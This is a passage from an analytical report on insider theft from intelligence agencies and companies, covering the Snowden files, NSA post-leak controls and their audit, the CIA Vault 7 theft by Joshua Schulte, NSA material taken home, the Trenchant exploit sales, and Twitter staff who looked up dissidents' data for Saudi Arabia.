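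Snowden gave archives of documents to the journalists Greenwald, Poitras, Gellman and Ewen MacAskill. The committee's published review does not include the number of documents they received. Snowden says he never shared the whole collection with anyone. By August 2016, news organisations had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of the 1.5 million documents, or less than 0.1 percent.

Estimates of the damage depend heavily on which of these groups an agency examined. The Defense Department assumed the worst and reviewed all 1.5 million documents. As of June 2016 it had identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which concerned its own capabilities. The House Intelligence Committee warned that American troops would face greater danger in a future conflict "if the Russian or Chinese governments have access to this information". The intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset and in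 May 2016 were still working through the documents the press had disclosed.

The committee also stated that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived in Moscow, but the published version of its report does not include the evidence. Contact alone would not show that he gave them files. The committee quoted a Russian member of parliament as saying that Snowden had shared intelligence, though a Russian politician had his own reasons to say so.

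### Gellman's criticisms

Gellman, who had reported on the files for The Washington Post and was writing a book about the case, called the committee's summary "aggressively dishonest". He acknowledged his stake in the case, but several of his objections are based on records.

The committee wrote that Snowden had never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma. Gellman had seen Maryland's official test report, which listed a diploma number and date, and a score of 3550, with 2250 needed to pass. The committee also accused Snowden of lying about why he left Army training. Snowden had said he broke both legs in a training accident, while the committee said he had shin splints. Army papers Gellman examined gave the diagnosis as stress fractures in both shins. The papers undermine the committee's version but do not confirm Snowden's.

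Gellman disputed the charge that Snowden had "doctored" his CIA performance evaluations. He said Snowden had found a security hole and demonstrated it with his supervisor's permission, changing only how the evaluation looked on screen. Gellman also doubted that an experienced engineer would have needed to steal the answers to an NSA employment test, but admitted he could not be sure. He accepted that Snowden had invented a medical reason for his last absence.

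Gellman was responding to a three-page summary. The full text, published three months later, kept the claim about the diploma but mentioned in a footnote that an associate of Snowden's said he had seen the school records. It cited as counterevidence a 2006 web post in which Snowden wrote that he had no diploma. A state test report is better evidence. Snowden dismissed the full text as "rifled with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016).

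Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Just Security's *No More Snowdens?*, complained instead that the committee had missed the chance to examine its own part in the affair. It was one of the two congressional committees responsible for overseeing the NSA.

These criticisms weaken the committee's portrait of Snowden more than its account of the copying. Gellman's article did not challenge the dates, which are awkward for Snowden. He has said his "breaking point" was the March 2013 congressional testimony of James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, but by then Snowden had been downloading files for eight months.

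The committee preferred to link the downloads to a workplace quarrel. In June 2012 Snowden installed a software update that crashed several servers, then copied a senior NSA executive on an angry email about who was at fault. A manager rebuked him on 22 June, and the downloads began 20 days later. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence of motive. A colleague from an earlier posting remembered Snowden saying the government had gone too far with surveillance, but another, in Hawaii, recalled that Snowden did not think the NSA was violating Americans' privacy.

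### The case for calling him a whistleblower

Greenwald's first article revealed that the NSA was collecting records of millions of Americans' telephone calls. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. A federal judge in New York upheld the programme in December 2013. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), an appeals court reversed that decision and held that Congress had never authorised collection on such a scale. Congress ended the bulk programme the same year. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), another appeals court found that the programme had broken the law and said it may have violated the Constitution. The two appeals court decisions strongly support the argument that the public should have known about the programme, though neither court was ruling on Snowden's conduct.

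The committee replied that Snowden was not a whistleblower in the legal sense, because he went to the press instead of an inspector general or Congress. Snowden has said he raised his concerns with more than ten officials, but the committee asked the NSA for evidence of this and found none. He did email the agency's lawyers in April 2013, but to ask whether an executive order could override a statute. The committee's further argument, that existing rules would have protected him from retaliation, is less convincing, because the committee conceded that the main whistleblower law for intelligence contractors did not explicitly prohibit reprisals. Gellman wrote that The Washington Post had examined the claim that Snowden could have relied on such protections and found it largely incorrect.

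The committee's stronger reply was that most of what Snowden copied had nothing to do with privacy and dealt with military, defence and intelligence programmes. It thought that even Snowden probably did not know everything the files contained. As with Manning's cables, nobody could have read so many documents before taking them. But the journalists published only a tiny fraction, so the contents of the whole collection are a poor guide to what the public learned. The telephone-records rulings can justify revealing that programme, but not copying more than a million unrelated files and carrying at least some of them abroad.

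### The NSA's response

In June 2013 the NSA began Secure the Net, a programme whose number of measures changed over time. Lincoln Daily News (2013) counted 41 that December, and the eventual total was 40. The measures included tagging data and tracking its use, closer oversight of staff and a two-person rule for places where people could access data. Anderson told NPR that by September 2013 the NSA had restricted thumb drives and other removable storage to areas under two-person control. The agency also planned to cut 90 percent of its system administrators and automate their work, according to Wagstaff's *Why it was easy for Edward Snowden to impersonate top NSA officials*.

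The two-person rule took several forms. In a data centre, two people must be present before either can touch the machines. For removable media, a second person must take part before anyone copies data onto a drive. Congress also directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its most powerful administrators and some of those in the tier below. The data-centre rule would have done little against Snowden, who worked at a desk. The House Intelligence Committee judged that he would have taken far less, or been stopped altogether, if the NSA had required two people for copying to removable media, automatically detected misuse of download tools, and disabled drives on most computers.

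### The 2016 audit

In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. Congress then ordered an independent check, which produced the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The public did not see it until June 2017, when the government released a censored version after a Freedom of Information Act request, Government Executive (2017) reported. The auditors tested seven measures that they thought mattered most for controlling privileged users, and visited four sites, none of them in Hawaii. They found the following:

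| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Create a tiered system of administrator rights | Done |
| Establish how many administrators there were | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done |
| Monitor privileged users with automated tools | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
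| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done effectively |

The Department of Defense Inspector General found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, so a single person already inside the room could have reached the equipment. Some high-risk administrators still did not have to provide a second proof of identity.

The NSA's attempts to reduce the number of privileged users showed how little it had known about them. Before the leak, it had tracked them on a manually kept spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In the summer of 2013, it took privileges away from some users and made them reapply. It then reported the new total as a reduction, although it could not support the original figure. The auditors said the NSA should have used the new total as the starting point for cuts, but the number of privileged users kept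 rising.

Much the same happened with the people authorised to move data on removable media. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 the agency made them all reapply, declared that their number had fallen and marked the measure complete, but the number rose steadily over the next year. These people were allowed to do what Snowden had done without permission, so the increase weakened one of the most relevant controls.

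The NSA called its progress "a good news story". Its technology director said the agency had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that nobody could eliminate insider risk. The auditors accepted both points but said the NSA should have had a plan for measuring whether each step worked. Three years after the leak, three of the seven measures they examined had not met their purpose, including two that the NSA had reported as complete. The auditors had deliberately chosen high-risk measures, so their findings do not give a completion rate for all 40.

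A follow-up audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), is so heavily censored that few of its findings are legible, but its recommendations are clearer. In December 2017 the auditors told the NSA to identify every desktop computer on its network and work out how to add user activity monitoring to those that lacked it.

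## Thefts of hacking tools from the CIA, the NSA and a contractor

Intelligence agencies write software for breaking into computers and phones, and insiders have taken such software from the CIA, the NSA and a private contractor. Much of it relies on exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in a product. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the product's maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed. Anyone with a copy can use it until the maker repairs the flaw, after which it loses much of its value.

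On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. In October the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called their theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. Senator Ron Wyden released a heavily censored version of the report in June 2020. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software developer, of the theft.

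### The development network

The stolen files came from DevLAN, the network where the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence built its tools. The developers kept source code in a repository called Stash, and guides and notes on a shared site called Confluence. WikiLeaks published user manuals, training guides and a limited amount of source code from both. By October 2017 it had described 35 tools in some detail.

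The task force estimated that the thief took at least 180 gigabytes, equivalent to 11.6 million pages of text, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, or 2.2 billion pages. The Washington Examiner's *Fixation on cyber weapons left CIA hackers vulnerable to leaks* gave only the upper estimate. The range is wide because DevLAN had no user activity monitoring and little ability to audit its servers. The task force acknowledged that it was making "educated assumptions" about both the size and the timing of the loss.

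Most of the tools were not in compartments, so a developer working on one could usually reach the others. Users shared administrator passwords, so a log entry for an administrator did not necessarily identify a person. The network had no effective controls on removable media, and users could access old data indefinitely. The center had also not planned how to limit the damage if a tool became public.

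The Register (2020) reported from Schulte's first trial that his team had posted its shared passwords on its intranet, reasoning that only members of the branch could see them. In chat messages, team members joked about how the CIA's security staff would react if they found out. Limiting access to the branch protects passwords from outsiders, but not from a member who turns against the branch.

The CIA learned of the theft almost a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the networks that individual units ran for their own operations.

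WikiLeaks said that it had released only a small part of what it held. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, which contained the final versions of all the finished tools. It gave three reasons:

- The Gold folder had better protection than the rest of DevLAN.
- WikiLeaks had published material from Stash even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use.
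- Gold took up several terabytes, which made it harder to export.

The second reason is a guess about what WikiLeaks would have done, and WikiLeaks might have held back its best material. People also cite the third reason as a defence for AI model weights, but it depends on how the thief moves the data. Several terabytes take a long time to send over a network but fit on a few large drives, and DevLAN did little to control drives. The first reason, the folder's better protection, is probably the strongest, and it also shows that the center could secure a folder when it chose to.

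### Office security and the case for speed

The CIA protected its ordinary office network much better than the one that held its hacking tools. According to the CIA task force, the agency had been an early leader in securing its enterprise system, the main network its staff used. But it let units build and run mission systems outside the control of the central technology staff, and the owners largely decided how to police themselves. The task force called this "shadow IT". No single officer had the power to make every system secure, so nobody was accountable when a system was insecure.

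Among privileged users, the CIA gave frequent security reviews and training to administrators of its enterprise network, but not to those who ran mission systems or to the developers of its hacking tools. National standards of November 2012 required agencies to monitor users on classified networks, but the CIA had been slow to extend monitoring beyond its main network. The task force blamed the delay on choices about resources and on "cultural resistance".

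DevLAN was officially accredited, and the task force agreed with the center that the network had met all the agency's requirements at the time. Those requirements did not include monitoring.

Developers also have practical reasons for wanting a looser network. They install unusual software, restore old versions of their work and often need administrator rights to test a program. Antivirus software is a particular nuisance to people who write hacking tools, because it is designed to find and remove such programs. A separate development network solves these problems and keeps risky code away from everyone else's computers, but it doesn't protect against an insider who already works on that network.

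The agency argued for speed because its officers needed the tools. The task force accepted that the center was under pressure to meet "growing and critical mission needs" and that separate systems often served a valid purpose. It considered blaming the center's current managers unfair, since most of them had arrived after the theft. It asked the agency to distinguish sensible risks from shortcuts that left it exposed for little benefit, rather than to stop taking risks.

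Some of the missing controls, such as individual administrator accounts and a copy of the logs on a machine outside the developers' control, would hardly have slowed developers down. Developers have more reason to resist compartments, because working in small groups makes it harder to save time by reusing each other's work. The task force nevertheless recommended splitting up the tools, the knowledge and the people, with strict need-to-know access to zero-day exploits, because it judged the threat to this information to be exceptional.

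Wyden also blamed Congress. In a letter reported in FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks*, he wrote that lawmakers had exempted intelligence agencies from the federal government's baseline cybersecurity rules because they expected the agencies to do better than the minimum, and he called the exemption a mistake. A CIA spokesman declined to discuss the task force's findings but told The Washington Post that the agency worked to adopt the best available technology.

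### Schulte's administrator rights

Schulte developed tools at the center from 2012 to 2016 and for a time also administered one of its servers. He fell out with another developer, and in March 2016 his managers moved him to a different branch. The quarrels had begun with a fight involving toy foam-dart guns, according to emptywheel (2020), a national-security blog that followed the case closely.

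The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes what followed, based on the court record. In April, Schulte used his administrator powers to give himself control of a project he had been taken off in the move. His superiors noticed, warned him and ordered the transfer of administrator rights from the developers to another division. But he had already secretly opened an administrator session on a server, and it stayed open after the change. On 20 April, after the other developers had gone home, he used the session to restore his access and copy the backups of the center's tool archives. He then returned the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks from home and wiped his computer's drives on 5 May.

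Prosecutors said that Schulte had acted out of anger and wanted to punish colleagues he believed had wronged him. They told the jury that he had boasted that he could get himself back into the network, according to the transcript of their closing argument, *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022). He left the agency in November 2016.

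Schulte's managers reacted much faster than the supervisors of Ames or Teixeira. They noticed the abuse within days and removed his access rights. But they treated it as a breach of discipline, not as evidence that somebody with his skills might already have another way in. The warning they gave him was no substitute for a technical check for sessions that were still open. The task force, whose published text does not discuss Schulte by name, found that the CIA had failed to coordinate its response to warning signs. Line managers, security officers, medical staff and personnel staff had sometimes not combined what they knew.

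Schulte was an obvious suspect once the CIA knew of the loss. The FBI first interviewed him on 15 March 2017, eight days after WikiLeaks began publishing. Almost all of the eleven months between the theft and his detection had passed before anyone realised that the files were gone.

### Three trials

The FBI searched Schulte's New York apartment in March 2017 and found images of child sexual abuse on his computer. It arrested him over the images that August, and a grand jury indicted him for the leak in June 2018. While in jail awaiting trial, he used smuggled phones to send a reporter classified information about the CIA's development network and its staff, which led to further charges.

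At Schulte's first trial, in early 2020, the defence argued that because the branch shared passwords, anyone in it could have logged in as an administrator and taken the files. Many CIA witnesses described the office quarrels in detail. In emptywheel's view, this turned the jury's attention from the computer evidence to whether Schulte's complaints had merit. On 9 March 2020 the jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to the FBI. It could not agree on the theft and leak charges, and the judge declared a mistrial on those.

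Schulte represented himself at the second trial, in the summer of 2022. According to Courthouse News, he argued that the network was so insecure and poorly monitored that the government could not prove who had taken the files, when or how. The task force had already described the network in similar terms. A missing control can help an insider hide a theft and later allow the defence to blame other people. But prosecutors could make their case without showing that the network was secure, because FBI specialists had recovered traces of what Schulte did on 20 April. The prosecution compared these traces to security-camera footage of a burglar making himself a key to a bank vault.

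On 13 July 2022 the jury convicted Schulte on nine counts: four under the Espionage Act, four of computer hacking and one of obstructing justice. Two of the Espionage Act counts concerned what he had sent or tried to send from jail. In August 2023 Judge Jesse Furman set aside the obstruction conviction and upheld the other eight, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). He found that Schulte had lied to the FBI but had not intended to obstruct a grand jury. In September a third jury convicted Schulte over the images.

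Furman sentenced Schulte to 40 years on 1 February 2024. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former CIA agent accused of sending classified information to WikiLeaks* attributes 33 years and four months of this to the espionage and hacking charges and the rest to the images. The 33 years and four months also cover his convictions for contempt and lying. Schulte has always denied being the source. Lee's *In Josh Schulte Case Press Won Some CIPA Unsealing* reports that in July 2025 Furman refused to delay the forfeiture of Schulte's electronics while he appealed.

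Schulte's sentence was the longest yet for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional espionage, according to *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, from the press-freedom group RCFP. Apart from Manning's, which a military court imposed, the next longest at the time was 63 months. Prosecutors had asked for life and compared Schulte with Ames and Hanssen. Because he had sent the files to WikiLeaks and not to a foreign power, they charged him under a different section of the Espionage Act from the one used against those two. That section has the same intent requirement and had never before been applied to a leaker. RCFP worried that prosecutors could stretch this argument to cover people who give documents to journalists. It also saw the case as unusual in some ways, because Schulte went to trial three times and the judge found that he had no remorse.

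### How much Vault 7 damaged

At trial, a former CIA deputy director called the leak a "digital Pearl Harbor", and the Justice Department said it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Prosecutors said the CIA had to shelve and rewrite tools, stop operations and largely rebuild its ability to spy by computer. They also said publication endangered the people who had helped place the tools on foreign networks.

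An opinion article, Scoop's *Unaccountable Hackers*, dismisses such claims, citing an Axios report that most of the documents were instruction manuals for old hacking tools. The task force described what WikiLeaks released in fairly similar terms. But an old manual can still do harm if it helps a foreign security service recognise a tool on its computers and work out who put it there. The CIA also had to assume that WikiLeaks held all of Stash and Confluence, whatever it chose to publish. The claimed cost of replacing the tools is therefore more credible than the claimed danger to individuals, for which little specific evidence is public. Furman said that the full extent of the damage would probably never be known, though he had no doubt that it was massive.

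### Material taken home from the NSA

Harold Martin and Nghia Pho kept NSA secrets at home. Prosecutors did not charge either man with giving them to anyone, so neither case counts as a leak or espionage.

Martin worked for the NSA and other agencies through a series of contractors, the last of which was Booz Allen Hamilton, Snowden's final employer. He took home classified papers and computer files for about twenty years, beginning in the 1990s. In August 2016 FBI agents searched his Maryland home and found material in the house, a shed and his car. Prosecutors estimated that his devices held about 50 terabytes of data, but did not claim that all of it was classified. His lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder. He pleaded guilty in March 2019 to one count of wilfully retaining national defence information, and the court sentenced him that July to nine years in prison.

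An outside tip exposed Martin. Politico reported in 2019 that someone using his Twitter account had sent cryptic messages to researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, who passed them to the NSA. Martin had kept taking material the whole time the agency was tightening its controls because of Snowden.

Pho was an NSA employee who developed tools for the unit that broke into foreign computers. Between 2010 and 2015 he took classified material home. He said he did this to get more work done and earn better performance reviews. He pleaded guilty in December 2017 and was sentenced to five and a half years in prison in September 2018. His motive was more innocent than Schulte's, but his home computer had none of the NSA's protection.

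American newspapers reported that Russian government hackers had obtained NSA files from Pho's computer through its Kaspersky antivirus software. Kaspersky, a Russian company, denied helping them. It said that its software had flagged some NSA tools as malicious and sent the company a copy for analysis, as it would with any suspicious file, and that the company had then deleted the copy.

### The Shadow Brokers

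In August 2016 a person or group using the name Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools online and offered to auction more. A release in April 2017 included EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain. In June the NotPetya attack, which also used EternalBlue, caused large losses at shipping, drug and food companies. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

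The US government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the tools or charged anyone with supplying them. The blog emptywheel argues, without official confirmation, that the tools came from Pho's computer, and that by loading the files onto it he made possible a success that normally requires a spy like Hanssen or Ames. Martin attracted suspicion because he had similar material and his account sent the odd messages at about the time of the first release. The Shadow Brokers kept posting for months after his arrest, so he cannot have written the later posts, but he could still have been an unwitting source.

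The tools that the Shadow Brokers released may not have come from an insider. Hackers who break into foreign computers often work through other machines on the internet, and anyone who gains control of one of those machines may find tools left on it. The releases show how much harm stolen exploits can do, but they cannot count as an insider case without better evidence.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant

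Peter Williams, the general manager of Trenchant, sold his employer's exploits. Trenchant is a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that finds software flaws and builds tools to exploit them. Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Uren (2025). He then joined Linchpin Labs, one of two companies that L3Harris bought to form Trenchant.

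On 29 October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. He admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Trenchant meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams signed several written contracts with the broker, which agreed to pay him for each initial sale and to make further regular payments for technical support. Prosecutors said the deals were worth up to $4 million, and he spent his proceeds on property, holidays, jewellery and watches.

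Court papers identified the buyer only as "Company 3", but details read out at the plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero, CyberScoop reported. The Hacker News (2026) credits the journalist Kim Zetter with first disclosing the link. Operation Zero advertises that it buys exploits and resells them to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

The first charging document did not mention Trenchant, L3Harris or zero-days, according to *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools*. Reporters who suspected that the defendant, Peter Williams, was Trenchant's former boss had to ask the Justice Department, and a spokesperson confirmed it.

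On 24 February 2026 the court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. It also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million and acknowledged that he had harmed the intelligence services of the United States and Australia. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney, said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, though this does not show that anyone used them that way.

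Williams sold working exploits to a broker that counts the Russian government among its customers, but his sentence was less than a quarter of what Schulte received for the leak and related offences. Part of the difference comes from the charges. Prosecutors treated the tools Williams sold as stolen commercial property, and theft of trade secrets carries at most ten years per count. Williams also pleaded guilty, whereas Schulte went to trial three times and broke the law again in jail. Yet a secret sale can be worse for the owner of an exploit than publication. The CIA knew after Vault 7 that it had to replace its tools, but the buyer of a secret exploit has a strong reason to keep the owner from finding out.

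According to prosecutors, Trenchant discovered in 2024, well before Williams's arrest, that an unauthorised broker had one of its products, and it put Williams in charge of the inquiry. This gave him more control over the search than Hanssen, who could follow the FBI's search for a mole on his computer. The inquiry did not stop the thefts. The original charge, as summarised by O'Neill and Strohm (2025), covered April 2022 to August 2025. Early in 2025 Trenchant dismissed a developer, who later told TechCrunch that the company had made him a scapegoat for the leak. He said that he had worked on iPhone exploits and had never had access to the browser tools he was suspected of taking.

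## Twitter employees who worked for Saudi Arabia

Twitter, now called X, stored the email addresses and phone numbers of people who criticised their governments under assumed names. US prosecutors say that two of its employees looked up such users' details for Saudi Arabia in 2014 and 2015. In 2022 a jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent. The other, Ali Alzabarah, flew to Saudi Arabia before prosecutors charged him and has not stood trial.

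The fullest accounts of the evidence are a December 2022 order by the trial judge, Edward Chen, and a December 2024 opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Both appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026).

### The two jobs and the data they opened

Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter's San Francisco office in November 2013 as media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. He helped celebrities, journalists and officials use the service. He also passed on their complaints about impostors and requests for verification, the blue tick that confirmed an account was genuine. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, so getting on well with influential Saudis was a large part of the job.

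Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, had studied computer science in the United States on a Saudi scholarship. He joined Twitter in August 2013 as a site reliability engineer, helping to keep the service running. Like a system administrator, he had wide access because of the systems he maintained, and he could see more user data than Abouammo could.

Abouammo used an internal tool called Profile Viewer. Employees could enter a username to see the account's recent activity, email address, phone number and IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Yoel Roth, who led Twitter's trust and safety department, testified that an email address or phone number could help identify the person behind an account.

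FBI agent Letitia Wu's *Criminal Complaint* (2019) states that neither man's duties included a need to see users' private information. According to Chen's order, however, Twitter had given managers like Abouammo the Profile Viewer tool to assess verification requests and complaints. A manager checking a report of an impostor has good reason to look at the account but doesn't need its owner's phone number, and Profile Viewer displayed both together. Abouammo's lawyers used this to argue at trial that nobody could prove he had looked at the confidential part of the screen.

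Both men had signed agreements to keep user data confidential, and Twitter's security handbook prohibited sharing it with outsiders without approval. "Technical access is not authorization," Roth told the jury. Twitter thus had a written need-to-know rule, but the tool did not enforce it.

### Recruitment through an office tour

In May 2014 the U.S.-Saudi Arabian Business Council asked Abouammo to arrange a tour of Twitter's office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. One of the visitors that June was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Binasaker ran the prince's charitable foundation, MiSK, and managed his personal finances. On the day of the tour he asked Abouammo about verifying the prince's account, a routine request for someone in Abouammo's job.

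Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company, approached Abouammo that November. He described himself as an adviser to a senior member of the royal family and asked for an urgent meeting about their "mutual interest". On 5 December, while in London for a Twitter event, Abouammo met Binasaker, who gave him a Hublot watch. They also talked about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with more than a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption and incompetence.

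Twitter required staff to report gifts worth more than $100 and send them back. Abouammo tried to sell the watch instead, at one point for $42,000. A consignment shop had offered to sell it for $20,000, according to Wu.

Abouammo opened @mujtahidd's details on 12 December, a week after the London meeting, and on six more days over the next ten weeks. In January Binasaker emailed him a file of allegations that the account had broken Saudi law, with a note referring to their conversation in London. In February Binasaker complained that another account, @HSANATT, was impersonating a Saudi official, and Twitter suspended it. Handling such complaints was Abouammo's job, but he looked up the account's email address after Twitter had already suspended it.

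Binasaker wired $100,000 on 13 February 2015 to a Lebanese bank account opened ten days earlier in the name of Abouammo's father. Abouammo moved some of the money to his American account in sums of about $10,000, marked "family fund". Binasaker sent another $100,000 that July and another $100,000 in January 2016, by which time Abouammo had left Twitter and become a social media consultant. When Binasaker apologised that the July payment was late, Abouammo replied, "Need anything from Twitter?"

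By then Binasaker had met Alzabarah, another Twitter employee. Abouammo knew that Alzabarah wanted a job in Saudi Arabia and had introduced them. Alzabarah sent his CV to Almutairi, and on 14 May 2015 he flew to Washington to meet Binasaker, who was visiting with a Saudi delegation. A week later Alzabarah began accessing the @mujtahidd account, and he continued until at least September. Abouammo left Twitter the day after Alzabarah first accessed the account.

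The two accounts that Abouammo accessed were a small part of what prosecutors alleged. In 2019 the Justice Department said that Saudi agents had searched Twitter's systems for personal information about known critics and thousands of other users. Prosecutors accused Alzabarah of viewing accounts on that scale, and no jury has considered that accusation.

Background checks like those used for security clearances would probably not have helped much. Abouammo was an American whose job included contact with influential Saudis. Alzabarah had closer ties to the kingdom, but so did many Saudis who worked honestly abroad. No public information links either man to the Saudi national whom prosecutors charged over a device at OpenAI in 2026.

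### A warning from outside

In late 2015 Twitter received a warning, reportedly from the FBI, that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah to look up the government's critics. In early December Twitter questioned him about @mujtahidd and suspended him. His detection lag, counted from the first look on 21 May, was a little over six months. The day after his suspension, he and his family left for Saudi Arabia, where he went to work for MiSK. Twitter had ended his access, but it had also let him know he had been caught while he was still free to travel.

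Twitter already had the evidence it needed, because a system called Guano logged each use of Profile Viewer. The head of Twitter's threat management team used these logs to investigate both men. As with Hanssen and Teixeira, the logs seem to have become useful only once somebody had a reason to read them. Without prior suspicion, they would have been hard to interpret. Abouammo's lawyers used them to show that other employees had also opened @mujtahidd, as might be expected with such a famous account. Abouammo stood out because of how often he returned to the account, his meetings with Binasaker and the money, but Twitter's logs showed only how often he viewed the account.

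Wu states that after December 2015, Twitter limited access to user information to people who needed it for their work. The change came too late to stop Abouammo, who had left in May. It is unclear when investigators first identified him. FBI agents came to his house in Seattle on 20 October 2018, nearly four years after he first opened the account. They chose that day because The New York Times was about to reveal their investigation.

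Abouammo told the agents that the watch was "plasticky and cheap" and worth about $500. He admitted that Binasaker had repeatedly asked him to open @mujtahidd and that he had done so, but denied passing on any private data. He said the money was for consulting after he left Twitter. The agents asked for proof, and he went upstairs to find an invoice. About half an hour later he emailed them one for $100,000. The file's metadata showed that it had been created during that half hour.

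### Acting as a foreign agent

The Justice Department announced the case in November 2019 in *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, after agents arrested Abouammo in Seattle. Prosecutors charged all three men under section 951 of the federal criminal code, which was also used against the former ambassador Victor Manuel Rocha. Section 951 makes it a crime to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official without first notifying the attorney general. The law exempts diplomats and carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

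The law grew out of the Espionage Act of 1917, but as in Rocha's case, prosecutors did not have to prove that a state secret was lost. This mattered because a dissident's phone number is not a state secret. Few foreign agents of this kind would notify the attorney general, so the dispute at trial is usually over whether a foreign government controlled the defendant.

Abouammo argued that Binasaker was not a foreign official, because he held no public office and ran charities. Prosecutors produced Binasaker's application for a diplomatic visa, on which he had described himself as a "foreign official/employee" and named the royal court as his employer. The Ninth Circuit said a rational jury could have found that Binasaker was an official. It added that the question did not matter, because the law also covers people who work for a foreign government, and the evidence that Abouammo had done so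 was "sufficient, if not overwhelming".

The larger gap in the evidence was that nobody found a message in which Abouammo sent Binasaker a user's details. The two men used WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that only the participants can read them, and investigators never recovered theirs. Chen acknowledged that no direct evidence showed Abouammo handing over the data, but he thought the jury could infer it from the order of the meetings, the emails about the accounts, the visits to those accounts and the payments. This seems reasonable, because it's hard to think what else Binasaker was buying for $100,000 in February 2015, when Abouammo was still a Twitter employee and could not yet have earned the money as a consultant.

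The defence suggested that Saudis were simply generous. One of Abouammo's colleagues had accepted concert tickets and signed sports memorabilia from partners in Russia, and a Twitter vice-president had enjoyed a day of camel rides in Saudi Arabia. Chen replied that camel rides were fundamentally different from $200,000 sent through a foreign bank account. He was less sure about the charge that Abouammo had conspired with Alzabarah and Almutairi, because Abouammo might have introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker just to help him find a job. Chen called this "somewhat of a close call" but upheld the verdict, which convicted only Abouammo.

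### What stands after the Supreme Court's ruling

The jury returned a mixed verdict on 9 August 2022. Chen later sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison, below the 70 to 87 months that federal guidelines recommended. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but set aside the sentence because the trial court had used an outdated method to calculate the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024).

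Abouammo then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether the government could try him in San Francisco, where the investigating agents worked, for a false invoice he had made at home in Seattle. In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the Court unanimously sided with him on 11 June. The Constitution requires a trial in the state and district where the crime took place. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the law on false records prohibits one act, falsifying the document. A person who does this to obstruct an investigation has committed the crime even if he then leaves the document in a drawer. Abouammo's crime therefore took place in Seattle, even though he intended to mislead agents in San Francisco.

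The Supreme Court overturned the obstruction conviction because of where the case was tried. It did not find that the invoice was genuine or that the evidence was weak, and it left his other convictions in place, as Raymond explains in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

| Charge | Jury's verdict, 2022 | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
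| Acting as an agent of a foreign government | Guilty | Conviction stands |
| Conspiracy to commit fraud | Guilty | Conviction stands |
| Fraud on Twitter, one count | Guilty | Conviction stands |
| Fraud on Twitter, five counts | Not guilty | Acquittals stand |
| Money laundering, two counts | Guilty | Convictions stand |
| Falsifying a record | Guilty | Overturned because of where the trial took place |

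The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists nine further fraud counts that were dismissed without prejudice, meaning without a finding either way. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts. As of early October 2026, no result appears to be public, nor does a new sentence to replace the one the Ninth Circuit set aside. A new sentence may make little practical difference, since Abouammo left prison in June 2025.

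### Harm to dissidents

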